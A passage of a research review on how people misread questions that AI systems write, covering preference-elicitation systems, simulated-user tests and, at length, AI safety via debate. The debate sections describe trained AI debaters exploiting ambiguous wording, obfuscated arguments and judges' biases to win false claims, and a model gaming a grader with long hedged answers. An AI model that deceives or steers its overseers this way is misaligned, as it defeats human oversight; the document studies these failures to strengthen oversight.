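*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends OPEN's approach to investment advice. The program can ask a client to choose between two portfolios, say which of two considerations matters more, confirm a strict limit, or explain something in their own words. It scores the candidate questions as templates, and a language model then words only the highest-scoring one. This saves money, but the score can't reflect how clear the final sentence is. If the most informative question is also the hardest to word clearly, GUIDE will still ask it, much as the checkout agent kept asking its ambiguous question.

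When clients answer in free text, the system also has to translate their English back into numbers. A language model rates the client's statement as positive or negative on every consideration, and the program adjusts its weights to match. The model may misread the answer even if the client understood the question perfectly. The OPEN study also tested a chatbot that asked open-ended questions, and one participant complained that it "did not seem to pick up on many parts of my input".

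Even the name of a consideration can mislead. GUIDE scores each portfolio on "risk tolerance" with a formula that subtracts points for risk, volatility and shares and adds points for bonds and liquidity. A high weight on "risk tolerance" therefore favors safe portfolios. If the language model writes the question "Which matters more to you, risk tolerance or low fees?", a bold investor might well answer "risk tolerance" and get more cautious recommendations. Tiwari and colleagues say that the free-text step takes the direction of each formula into account, but in their example "I love volatility" counts as higher risk tolerance, which is the everyday meaning, not the formula's. GUIDE did well with a simulated investor who liked risk, so the software presumably corrects for this somewhere.

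A fixed template avoids some of these problems. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) taught a robot arm to carry a cup across a table by having people guide it through the movement. If the distance from a laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot's software, called ASQ, identifies features like this, reports "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations. It assumes that the person was paying attention to the laptop in those, and uses them mainly to learn about that feature.

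The template keeps irrelevant items such as kimchi out of the question, but the wording still has to match what ASQ measures, which is the horizontal distance between the robot's hand and the laptop. If someone lifts the cup high above the laptop, they have increased the distance in the ordinary sense, but the robot will record no change.

Other systems write questions in English first and then score them, as BED-LLM does in Twenty Questions. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a robot that puts groceries in a refrigerator. A language model uses two demonstrations to propose five written preferences, such as a shelf for each kind of food, and then writes 20 yes-or-no questions that might distinguish them. For each preference, a language model answers every question as a user who holds that preference. The relative strength of its "yes" and its "no" serves as the response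 model. The robot then asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

Scoring the finished sentence can screen out muddled questions. If the simulated users would answer such a question unpredictably, it gets a low score, and the robot asks something else. There is also no separate list of numbers that the English could fail to match. The intended query is the sentence as the language model interpreted it when predicting the answers, so drift occurs when a person interprets the sentence differently.

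### When a question is worth asking

An informative answer may make no difference to what the assistant does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, which asks a question only if the answer is expected to improve the result by more than the penalty for asking. A language model proposes five interpretations of the user's request and five possible questions. It then simulates a user's answer to each question under each interpretation, and estimates how good the assistant's response would be after that answer.

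One of the requests in their tests was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn did in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means the older film. Answering "Gwenn" at once has an expected score of 0.7. If asking which film the user means lowers the score by 0.25 for the time and annoyance, and the user's reply always makes the film clear, asking has an expected score of 0.75, so the assistant should ask.

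But suppose one reply in ten points the assistant to the wrong film because the user misread the question. Asking is then worth 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, so the assistant should answer without asking. An assistant that ignores drift will overestimate the value of its questions and ask too many.

REVOIR takes into account that users can often correct a wrong answer afterwards. With a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, it asked about half as many questions when corrections were possible, and its final answers were slightly better. An answer also gives the user something concrete to react to. It is easier to notice that Gwenn is the wrong actor than that "Which version?" could refer to the film or the soundtrack.

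### Who answered the questions

| System | What the update uses | Who answered | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | Two lists of topics and the user's choice | 39 to 48 people per group | Predictions of choices between real articles |
| GUIDE | Choices, rules, and a model's ratings of free text | Claude Sonnet 5, playing five investors | How far the recommended portfolio fell short of the best one |
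| ASQ | New demonstrations, mainly for the feature the robot named | 12 people, after tests in simulation | How well the learned goal ranked the robot's movements |
| APRICOT | A yes or no, and a model's predicted answers | A language model with a written preference | Whether the inferred preference matched the written one |
| REVOIR | A model's rating of how well each interpretation fits the conversation | GPT-4o-mini, with the true meaning of the request | Quality of the final answer and number of questions |

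Language models played the user in the main tests of three of these five systems. A simulated user is cheap, doesn't tire, and has a known preference, so researchers can run thousands of conversations and measure exactly how far each one went wrong. With simulated users, Wang and colleagues found that APRICOT identified the right preference in 58% of 100 cases, asking 2.15 questions on average. A language model without APRICOT's calculation reached 39% and asked more than three times as many questions. In one example, a similar program misinterpreted the user's "no" and chose the wrong preference. Simulation is a good way to catch such errors.

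Testing on simulated users is a poor way to catch misread questions. Suppose a man keeps vegetables on the top shelf and fruit on the bottom one, and thinks of tomatoes as fruit. The robot asks, "Do tomatoes and other vegetables go on the top shelf?" He says no, because his tomatoes are at the bottom. A simulated user is given only the sentence "vegetables on the top shelf, fruit on the bottom", and may well say yes. The language model that predicts how someone with this preference would answer is given the same sentence, so it may well predict yes too. If so, the simulated answer supports the correct preference, and the test doesn't show that the man's real "no" would count against it.

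APRICOT's trials with a real robot could not have revealed such an error either, because Wang and colleagues measured how often the robot placed objects according to the inferred preference, whether or not the inference was right.

Suppose the system reads a share h of its questions differently from the person it is meant to serve, and a simulated user reads a share s of them differently from that person. A simulated test can reveal only the questions that the system and the simulated user read differently from each other, and their share must lie between |h − s| and h + s. If h and s are both 20%, this share could be anywhere from zero to 40%. It is 32% when each question has only two possible readings and the two models err independently. When the models make exactly the same mistakes, the share is zero and the test detects no drift, although the system misjudges how this person reads one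 question in five.

Using different models for the assistant and the simulated user should help if their mistakes differ. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave the simulated user a different model and different instructions from the assistant's, and tested assistants from several companies. Models trained on much the same text may still interpret many questions the same way.

The GUIDE tests are more exposed to this problem. After five rounds, GUIDE's recommendations fell short of the best portfolio by an average of 0.038, compared with 0.560 for OPEN and 0.461 for PEBOL. PEBOL is a 2024 system in which a language model writes yes-or-no questions and then judges how well each option fits the reply. But GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 for its language steps, while OPEN and PEBOL used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The simulated investors ran on Claude Sonnet 5, from the same company as GUIDE's model. Nobody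 knows how much of the gap comes from GUIDE's better model, or from that model and the simulated investors' model interpreting text in similar ways. Some of the gap comes from GUIDE's ability to discover new considerations during the conversation, since the two versions without it fell short by 0.233 and 0.237, but that ability also depends on how a language model interprets what the client says.

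The simulated investors also suited GUIDE because each one's hidden preference was a weighted sum of portfolio features, the form that GUIDE assumes. Real clients may not know how much they care about volatility, or use the word to mean something else. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

Misreading might have contributed to one result in these simulations. Between the fifth round and the fifteenth, GUIDE's average shortfall rose from 0.038 to 0.081, while the shortfall of a version that could only ask clients to choose between portfolios fell from 0.042 to 0.027. Tiwari and colleagues think the rarer kinds of question disturbed an estimate that was already good. The result would look the same if either model sometimes misinterpreted those questions or the replies to them.

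### How closely simulated users resemble people

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with people. Annotators read finished conversations, along with what the user had meant, and said whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases (81%). However, the annotators were satisfied in 74 cases, so a simulated user that accepted every answer would have agreed with them slightly more often.

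The simulated user rejected 18 answers, and human annotators agreed with only 8 of those rejections. In six of the other ten cases, according to the paper, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. The simulated user applied its written instructions strictly and rejected these answers, while the annotators accepted them. The annotators only judged answers and never had to respond to a clarifying question, so the comparison can't show whether they would have read the questions as the simulated user did.

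People probably respond differently from simulated users. REVOIR's simulated user is instructed to say "That is irrelevant" if it can't answer from its background information. People rarely do this. The survey research showed that they seldom ask for help, and that many will give an opinion on an invented law. So when a badly worded question makes the simulated user refuse to answer, a person would confidently answer some other question instead.

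Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an inattentive user, who replied to one question in five with something like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR largely kept its advantage, and with the smaller model it did so even when such replies were much more frequent. But these replies are noise, since they favor no interpretation. A harder test would give the simulated user a different definition of a key word and have it answer by that definition. For example, researchers could have it count tomatoes as fruit in 10%, 20% and 40% of conversations and measure how quickly performance falls.

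A simulated user could stand in for people in tests of wording only if the same changes in wording affected both. Language models seem to react to wording differently than people do. In the experiment on labeling instructions described earlier, restructuring the clauses alone changed a model's results. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided using a model's raw probabilities to judge how well a reply fits an interpretation, because typos and the length of the text often affect those probabilities, whereas people overlook most typos. So a question may work well on a simulated user because of something no person would notice, and a framing that sways half of all people may have no effect on the model.

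Models that act as judges raise a similar concern. In the same study, the model that graded the final answers agreed with people in 41 of the 57 pairs where people had a preference. It didn't penalize long answers that covered every interpretation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the question about Santa by listing the actors from several versions, which was a good strategy for the test but not necessarily for someone who wanted one name.

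### Reading the question back

A system could ask users to restate its question in their own words, as cognitive interviewers do. None of the systems above does this, probably because restating a question takes as long as answering it. This check would make most sense for the few questions whose answers matter a great deal.

Another check is to translate the wording back into a query. OPEN already has GPT-4 mark the topics of real articles when it predicts a choice, and it could have GPT-4 do the same for invented headlines. GPT-4 would probably mark the kimchi headline as science, food and health, which doesn't match the intended list. The program could then request a new headline or, better, update on all three marked topics, so that the user's choice also counts as evidence of an interest in health.

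This would catch changes that happen during writing, but not a person's misreading of the result. A model that checks its own work may also repeat its mistake. If GPT-4 treats kimchi purely as food, it will leave health out both times. Using a different model for the check would help for the same reason it helps with simulated users, and having people check a sample would help more.

Asking a question in several wordings guards against accidents of phrasing. OPEN could write three pairs of headlines for the same two lists. A user who picks science and food all three times probably isn't reacting to kimchi. But asking three questions takes three times as long, and it doesn't help if the user misreads all three in the same way.

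GUIDE makes a related comparison, between answers to different kinds of question. If a client has set a limit on risk but seems to favor a portfolio that exceeds it, the program can ask whether the limit is absolute. It also relaxes a strict rule that the client's choices keep violating. Such contradictions are worth checking because either the rule or the choices may have come from a misreading. The published tests switch all of GUIDE's extra question types on or off together, so they don't show how much this check contributes.

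### Showing people what the system has concluded

The best evidence is about another check, in which the system shows people its conclusions and lets them make corrections. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. A language model first listed reasons for preferring one option to another and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth for films or privacy for dilemmas. The researchers then linked each dimension to a direction in the learning system's numerical representation.

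Each participant made 20 choices. After every choice, some participants saw three written conclusions about their tastes, such as that they like highly emotional films. One group could keep or remove each conclusion. Another could change it on a five-level scale from preferring to skip such films to loving them. The table shows how much these corrections improved the system's predictions of choices it hadn't learned from, compared with the same system without the corrections.

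| Type of correction | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Choose a level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections usually helped, by a few percentage points. They helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, and the benefit shrank as it saw more. After the experiment, the researchers chose how much weight to give the corrections by testing different values on separate groups of participants. The best values were lower than the one the live software had used, which suggests that a system should treat a correction as useful but not conclusive evidence.

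The failure with films may be partly due to wording. Suppose someone picks *The Color Purple* and removes the statement that they like highly emotional films. They might mean that they dislike such films, that they like them but chose this one for its cast, or that they don't find it especially emotional. The system records a zero in all three cases. The five-level scale lets people express dislike, and it did better with films. But it did worse than the simpler method with dilemmas, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

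In all four cases, participants preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even in the case where the corrections did not improve accuracy. The preference was more than twice as strong for films as for dilemmas. Asking users whether a system has understood them can therefore be a misleading check. People who have just told a system that they love emotional films will recognize themselves in a profile that repeats this, whether or not the profile predicts what they will watch.

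People can also misread the conclusions on the screen. A language model labelled some films as having more "emotional depth" than others, and a participant may use the phrase differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced this risk with five practice rounds, in which participants learned how the dimensions applied and found out immediately whether they were right. An ordinary user of a shopping assistant wouldn't get that training.

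A system can also show what it would do instead of describing what it has concluded. In the ASQ study, Merker and colleagues had 12 people teach the robot under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, carried out the movement it currently rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers had told everyone the goal the robot was meant to learn, but people who watched the robot's attempt still often misidentified what it had failed to learn. When the robot named the feature, nearly everyone reported emphasizing it.

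Their movements fit those reports, since the features the robot hadn't named varied more than in the other two conditions. Naming the feature also improved learning, but only by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two conditions made the learned goal slightly worse. The gain depended on assuming that people had attended to the named feature. Without that assumption, the demonstrations from this condition did no better than the rest. When the researchers made the same assumption in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly, though 12 people are too few to rule out a real difference.

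Clear wording may therefore help in two ways, by changing what people do and by making the system's response model accurate. Five participants preferred the named feature, five preferred to watch the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance. One who preferred watching said it was easier to fix an existing movement than to start from an abstract description.

### Counting the misread questions

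None of these six papers reports a drift rate. The ASQ study comes closest, because the researchers asked people what they had emphasized and could compare their replies with what the robot had asked for. But the robot used a single template, and the researchers made sure it always named the right feature, so the result is weak evidence about questions a language model writes from scratch each time.

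Researchers could measure this fairly easily for a system like OPEN. They could show people the invented articles from 200 of its questions and have them tick which of the ten topics each article is about. Comparing the ticks with the original lists would show how often the writing step had changed the query. If the true rate were about 20%, a sample of this size would estimate it to within about six percentage points.

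Researchers could assign tastes to a second group, just as players in the delivery game were assigned rewards. They might tell these people that they enjoy science and food, are bored by politics and sports, and have no feelings about the other six topics. These preferences would determine the correct answer to many of the questions. Some wrong answers would be careless mistakes rather than misreadings, so the researchers would also have to ask people why they chose their answers. Someone who replied "I thought you meant this article, not the topic" would have misread the question. Tests with simulated users have so far had no way to collect such explanations.

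## Debate with human judges and ambiguous claims

An AI system that argues in front of a human judge may have a lot to gain from being misread, unlike an assistant that words a question badly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed such arguments as a way to supervise AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the more truthful and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so both agents learn to argue in whatever way persuades judges.

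The judge doesn't need to understand the whole subject, because the debaters can narrow the dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a company's software. One debater wrote the change, and the other says a certain function returns the wrong value. They trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library (a package of ready-made code) the company is running. The judge can check that without reading the rest of the code.

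The verdict on this one small claim decides the debate, and the debaters choose its wording. Suppose judges misread one phrasing in twenty in a way that helps a false claim. Someone who writes a single question has a 5% chance of accidentally choosing such a phrasing. A debater that tries 20 phrasings during training has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and training then reinforces its use of that phrasing. Drift harms a learner most when it favors one answer, and a debater can steer it towards the answer it is defending.

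Debate also offers some protection that surveys lack, because a debater who is losing due to a misreading has a strong reason to point it out, whereas a respondent and an interviewer may both fail to notice one. Whether debate reduces or worsens drift therefore depends on whether an honest debater can expose a misreading in the little space available.

### The 2019 trials

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes trials that a team at OpenAI ran with people as the debaters. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

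The first debates were in free text and didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. The team responded with a stricter format, in which each debater supported a position with a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single objection. The judge decided the whole debate mainly on the final round.

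Each argument could have only 250 characters, which made it hard to refer precisely to unfamiliar concepts. Dishonest debaters could wait to see which part of an argument came under attack and then claim whichever meaning best defended that part.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A dishonest debater says there are five, arguing that there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The argument depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

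| Reading of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in it | Are there two? | Can we add the two counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because 5 would count twice |
| Excludes 5 | 7 | No | Yes |

The dishonest debater can include 5 if the opponent disputes the count of two, and exclude it if the opponent disputes the addition.

The same thing happened in the physics debates, where it was harder to spot. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, so a 900-kilogram iceberg pushes aside 900 litres. Suppose that at first, 700 litres of ice and a 200-litre air bubble are below the waterline. After the air escapes and water fills the hole, 900 litres of ice are below the waterline. The displacement of the ice has increased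 by 200 litres, but the displacement of the whole iceberg, including any air inside it, is still 900 litres, and the tub overflows only if that total rises.

Both arguments depend on an ambiguous claim, X. One reading of X is true and another supports the conclusion, but no single reading is true and also supports the conclusion. Philosophers call a similar move the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged.

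A judge who accepts that "displacement increases" has correctly answered a question about the ice, but the argument then applies that answer to the whole iceberg. Testing the judge's physics wouldn't detect this drift, because the judge got the physics right.

Judges can't rule against everyone who is ambiguous, since an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too. When a phrase has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which the opponent meant. Asking for clarification becomes impractical when a precise explanation needs more text than the judge has time to read. The honest debater can also point out that the opponent used a word differently in an earlier round, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably and was hard for judges to follow.

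The published account gives examples and the researchers' impressions but no success rates. It is good evidence that people find this tactic when they have a reason to win, but it can't show how often the tactic works or how much better a trained AI would be at it.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination, which would work as follows between AI debaters:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
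2. Later, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant, in up to 200 characters.
3. The copy replies at the same length. It knows nothing about the later debate, so it can't tell which meaning would now be convenient.
4. The opponent can put the question to the copy several times, perhaps ten, and choose which reply to show the judge.

A statement therefore means whatever its author would have said it meant when writing it. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy usually says only the ice, the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to overflow, and if it usually says both, the claim that displacement increased. If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater can show the judge the refusal.

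A debater risks contradicting itself if its copies give different answers. If the copies gave each of two meanings half the time, ten replies would include a contradiction about 99.8% of the time. Even if each reply had only a one-in-ten chance of departing from the usual meaning, at least one of ten replies would do so 65% of the time.

Letting debaters choose which reply to show also creates a problem, because a dishonest debater can choose one that the honest debater worded badly. If an honest debater words one reply in twenty badly, about 40% of sets of ten replies would contain at least one bad reply. Showing the judge how many replies supported each meaning would probably be fairer than showing only one reply.

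Cross-examination settles what the debater meant, but the judge may still understand something different. A judge who thinks "displacement" means how far the iceberg has moved will misread the clarification as well as the original claim. The honest debater can try to explain the word, but the explanation takes up some of the judge's limited attention.

The question that starts the debate, which no debater wrote, can also be ambiguous. In *Debate update*, a sequel from the same year, Barnes and Christiano report that some physics problems left even the debaters unsure which answer was right. They added a "question-definer", a person who could explain what the problem meant without seeing the debate or the answer. The role resembles that of the conversational interviewers who explained survey terms, although here the debaters, rather than the judge, asked for the explanations.

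### What cross-examination adds in theory

Complexity theorists measure how much debate could achieve with ideal debaters by replacing the judge with a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Irving and colleagues showed that ordinary debate can then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which is almost certainly a larger class. If the answer to a problem in NEXP is yes, there is a proof of it, but the proof may be exponentially long.

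In one of their examples, a dishonest debater claims a false result for a computation with about a million steps. If the debaters could describe the computer's memory exactly at the halfway point, the honest one could tell which half contained an error. Continuing to halve the computation this way would isolate a single wrong step after 20 halvings. But an exact description of the memory at any step would be far too long for the judge, so the debaters can give only a vague one. The dishonest debater can then defend the first half under one interpretation of that description and the second half under another, much as the iceberg argument relied on two meanings of "displacement".

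With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent, saved at the start, about any detail of any step. The copy has no information about where the dispute has moved, so if its answers are consistent, they form a record of all million steps. The honest debater can then find the wrong step, and the judge needs to check only a few details. Repeating a question will reveal any inconsistency in the copy's answers.

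This result requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have realistic limits, judges can trust only a much smaller class of conclusions, called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof that is short enough for the debaters to write out in full and that a program can check quickly using random choices.

The reason is what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number known not to be prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater could choose a suitable number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but neither debater knows which. The debaters can break each claim into smaller ones without finding the error, and the dishonest debater will rarely have to defend a claim that anybody can refute.

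Cross-examination was meant to deal with ambiguous language, but nothing in that argument is ambiguous. A copy of the dishonest debater could explain every word consistently, and the argument could still be too large for the honest debater to know where to attack. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and they said that dishonest debaters could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied.

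### Later trials with people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the OpenAI team devised substitutes for saved copies. In one, if a debater explains an earlier statement in a way the opponent didn't expect, the opponent can go back to that point and argue differently. In another, each debater has a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers for the debater. This gives debaters a reason to leave their teammates clear notes about what they mean, but a teammate with poor notes may disagree with an honest debater.

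*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, asks whether anyone can replicate the benefit of cross-examination in human experiments and notes that more recent trials haven't used the method. Two larger studies from October 2026 don't appear to have used it either, so the evidence that it helps with people is still mainly the original team's impression.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covers five experiments with 507 human participants in total. Judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8%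 after).

Carro and colleagues included a rule against exploiting ambiguity. They worried that debaters trained to be truthful might end up arguing for the same position in different words. The rule therefore required each debater to argue consistently with a broader position, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. A debater with that position couldn't defend a false statement about US policy on supersonic flight by accepting that the airliners had existed and reinterpreting the statement to fit. The study had no comparison group without the rule, so it's unclear how much the rule contributed to the improvement.

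The other study provides some rare evidence about which question judges thought they were answering. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read one debate each about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. Afterwards, 242 of them explained their decision in English. Two researchers read the explanations and classified the task each judge seemed to have in mind:

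| What the judge seemed to be doing | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only trying to find the truth | 155 | 64% |
| Looking for clues that weren't in the story | 46 | 19% |
| Partly finding the truth, partly evaluating the arguments | 28 | 12% |
| Only evaluating the arguments | 13 | 5% |

The last group probably answered "Who argued better?" instead of "Who did it?", which would put the drift rate at about 5%. Including everyone in the mixed group would raise it to 17%, though some of them may have evaluated the arguments to work out who was guilty. The people looking for extra clues seem to have answered the intended question, but with the wrong evidence.

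These figures are rough. A third of the judges gave no usable explanation, and the rest explained themselves only after deciding. The two researchers initially agreed on 70% of these classifications, and on 84% after discussion. The task a judge seemed to be doing had no clear association with accuracy once the researchers accounted for how hard each story was.

The study's main result is that verdicts moved toward one side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) when the researchers changed the style or structure of that side's argument to make it more persuasive, without adding evidence from outside the story. Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. These effects don't measure drift, because a judge can understand that the question is who did it and still give too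 much weight to the first speech.

Clearer instructions might help the judges who misunderstood their task. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a prompt instructing an AI judge to base its verdict solely on whether one debater's original final answer is correct, and to ignore persuasive language. Liu and colleagues could give a similar instruction to a random half of their human judges and see whether fewer judges in that half evaluate only the arguments.

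### Judges who defer to the model

Judges may also understand the question and rely on the AI to answer it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Confirmation bias*, using two experiments in which people evaluated a language model's answers. They suspected that an earlier study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had made human oversight look more effective than it was. People in that study had outperformed both the model and people working alone, but they could have done so by using their own knowledge when they had it and accepting the model's answer otherwise. On factual questions, those who had longer conversations with the model were right less often.

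In the first of the new experiments, 192 people each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have known the answers. The model, GPT-3.5, answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its original answers.

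Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate. They deferred to the model less and were more accurate when it was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions with GPT-4's answers and had about 20 minutes per question for online research. Some also received the model's suggestions about what to check. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

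If the intended query is "Which answer is correct?", someone who thinks "the AI is usually right, so probably A" is still answering it, so their deference isn't drift. But if the system treats their answer as an independent check, the response model is wrong. A person who always accepts the AI's answer will agree with it whether it is right or wrong, so their agreement isn't evidence that the answer is correct.

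Deference can also hide drift, because someone who misunderstood the Lojban questions could still score 75% by copying the model. A researcher who saw only the score might conclude that the person had understood them. To test understanding, the researcher would have to ask what the questions meant or include enough items on which the model was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues reviewed 72 conversations in which a person gave the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In four of them, the person seemed to have been right by accident, having given the opposite answer to the one they intended. The researchers reviewed only correct answers of this kind, so we can't estimate from these four cases how common this mistake is.

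In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about supervising advanced AI in general. That seems right for debate in particular, since nobody in these experiments saw two debaters respond to each other. But the results give future trials a useful standard to beat, which is the accuracy a judge would get by always agreeing with the AI.

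### When judges are wrong on only a few questions

Debate might be able to tolerate a limited amount of human error if nobody can eliminate it. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. An answer based on a misreading counts as wrong if it differs from the correct answer to the intended question.

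In Irving's proposal, one AI debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. If Alice still wins, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of human answers being right. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

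Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace 100 answers. If Alice's argument depends on a single answer, he will replace it. If it needs only a majority of 300 answers that all support her, he would have to replace at least 150 to defeat it, so she wins.

Irving points out that the 1% could be a share of the questions people normally get or of the questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge, which could be very different. People might misread only 1% of ordinary questions, but if the debaters learn to ask only the ones people misread, the judge will misread every question in the debate.

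If a judge's error rate in ordinary life is ε, and no question is more than k times as common in debates as in ordinary life, the judge's error rate in debates is at most k × ε. With ε at 1%, a k of 5 limits the error rate in debates to 5%, but a k of 100 allows it to reach 100%. Training doesn't limit k, and a phrase the debaters invented has no ordinary error rate. A debater that learned to bring up complicated cases, like the lamps and babysitters from the survey experiments, could cause a normally reliable judge to make many errors.

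Developers can at least see which questions trained debaters ask. They could take a sample of these questions, have specialists work out the answers under the intended meaning, and count how often judges answer incorrectly. They would have to repeat this as training continued, since the debaters may find new questions that judges misread.

Bob also needs a way to say which answers he would replace, and a complete list could be too long to write out. Irving borrows a saved copy from cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debate's main question is known but before the debate starts. It can then ask Cliff about any question, and resets him each time so that he can't adapt to the debate. By asking him about a random sample of questions, it can check that he rejects no more than a fraction ε of them. Cliff would have to work out a lot in advance, and Irving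 didn't know how to spread that work over the debate.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many important questions have no known answers to check the judges' answers against. He also gave an analogy suggesting that the method is too strict. In it, the human judge is replaced by a perfect source that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all such questions, so Bob could replace the answers to all the relevant ones. Alice would then lose even if she was right, unless she could prove her claim without the source's help.

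The reply to the first point gave two partial solutions. Larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help to estimate ε if the distribution of questions is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work and then lower it a little. The second option "isn't amazing", according to the same reply, because it sets ε by what is practical instead of what is safe.

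The first option works better against errors caused by ignorance or haste than against misreading. A team that has more time but misreads "between" in the same way will still be wrong, and its agreement may look like evidence that ε is small. The team would also need access to the person who wrote the question, or to a saved copy of the debater who did.

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person checks one model's answer, and the guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Misreading an instruction would be an error of the second kind. If these rates are at most 10% and 5%, a false claim survives one check at most 15% of the time and three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time. But if 5% of people misread the instruction the same way every time and so always pass the claim, it survives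 at least 5% of the time, however often they repeat the check.

### Arguments that can survive a few wrong answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, a person answers a small question. The debaters' payoffs depend partly on how far Bob's estimate was from that answer and on whether Alice was right about the direction of his error.

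In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could assign some doubt to each part of the argument without finding the false subclaim, and Alice couldn't show that any of his estimates was unreasonable. But he could use the same tactic against a correct argument if small doubts about its parts added up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice a win only if she can find a stable argument.

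Stability has an exact definition. Suppose the answer to each subclaim changes with a probability of at most ε, where ε now refers to a single subclaim instead of a share of all questions. An argument is ρ-stable if, however these changes are related to one another,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

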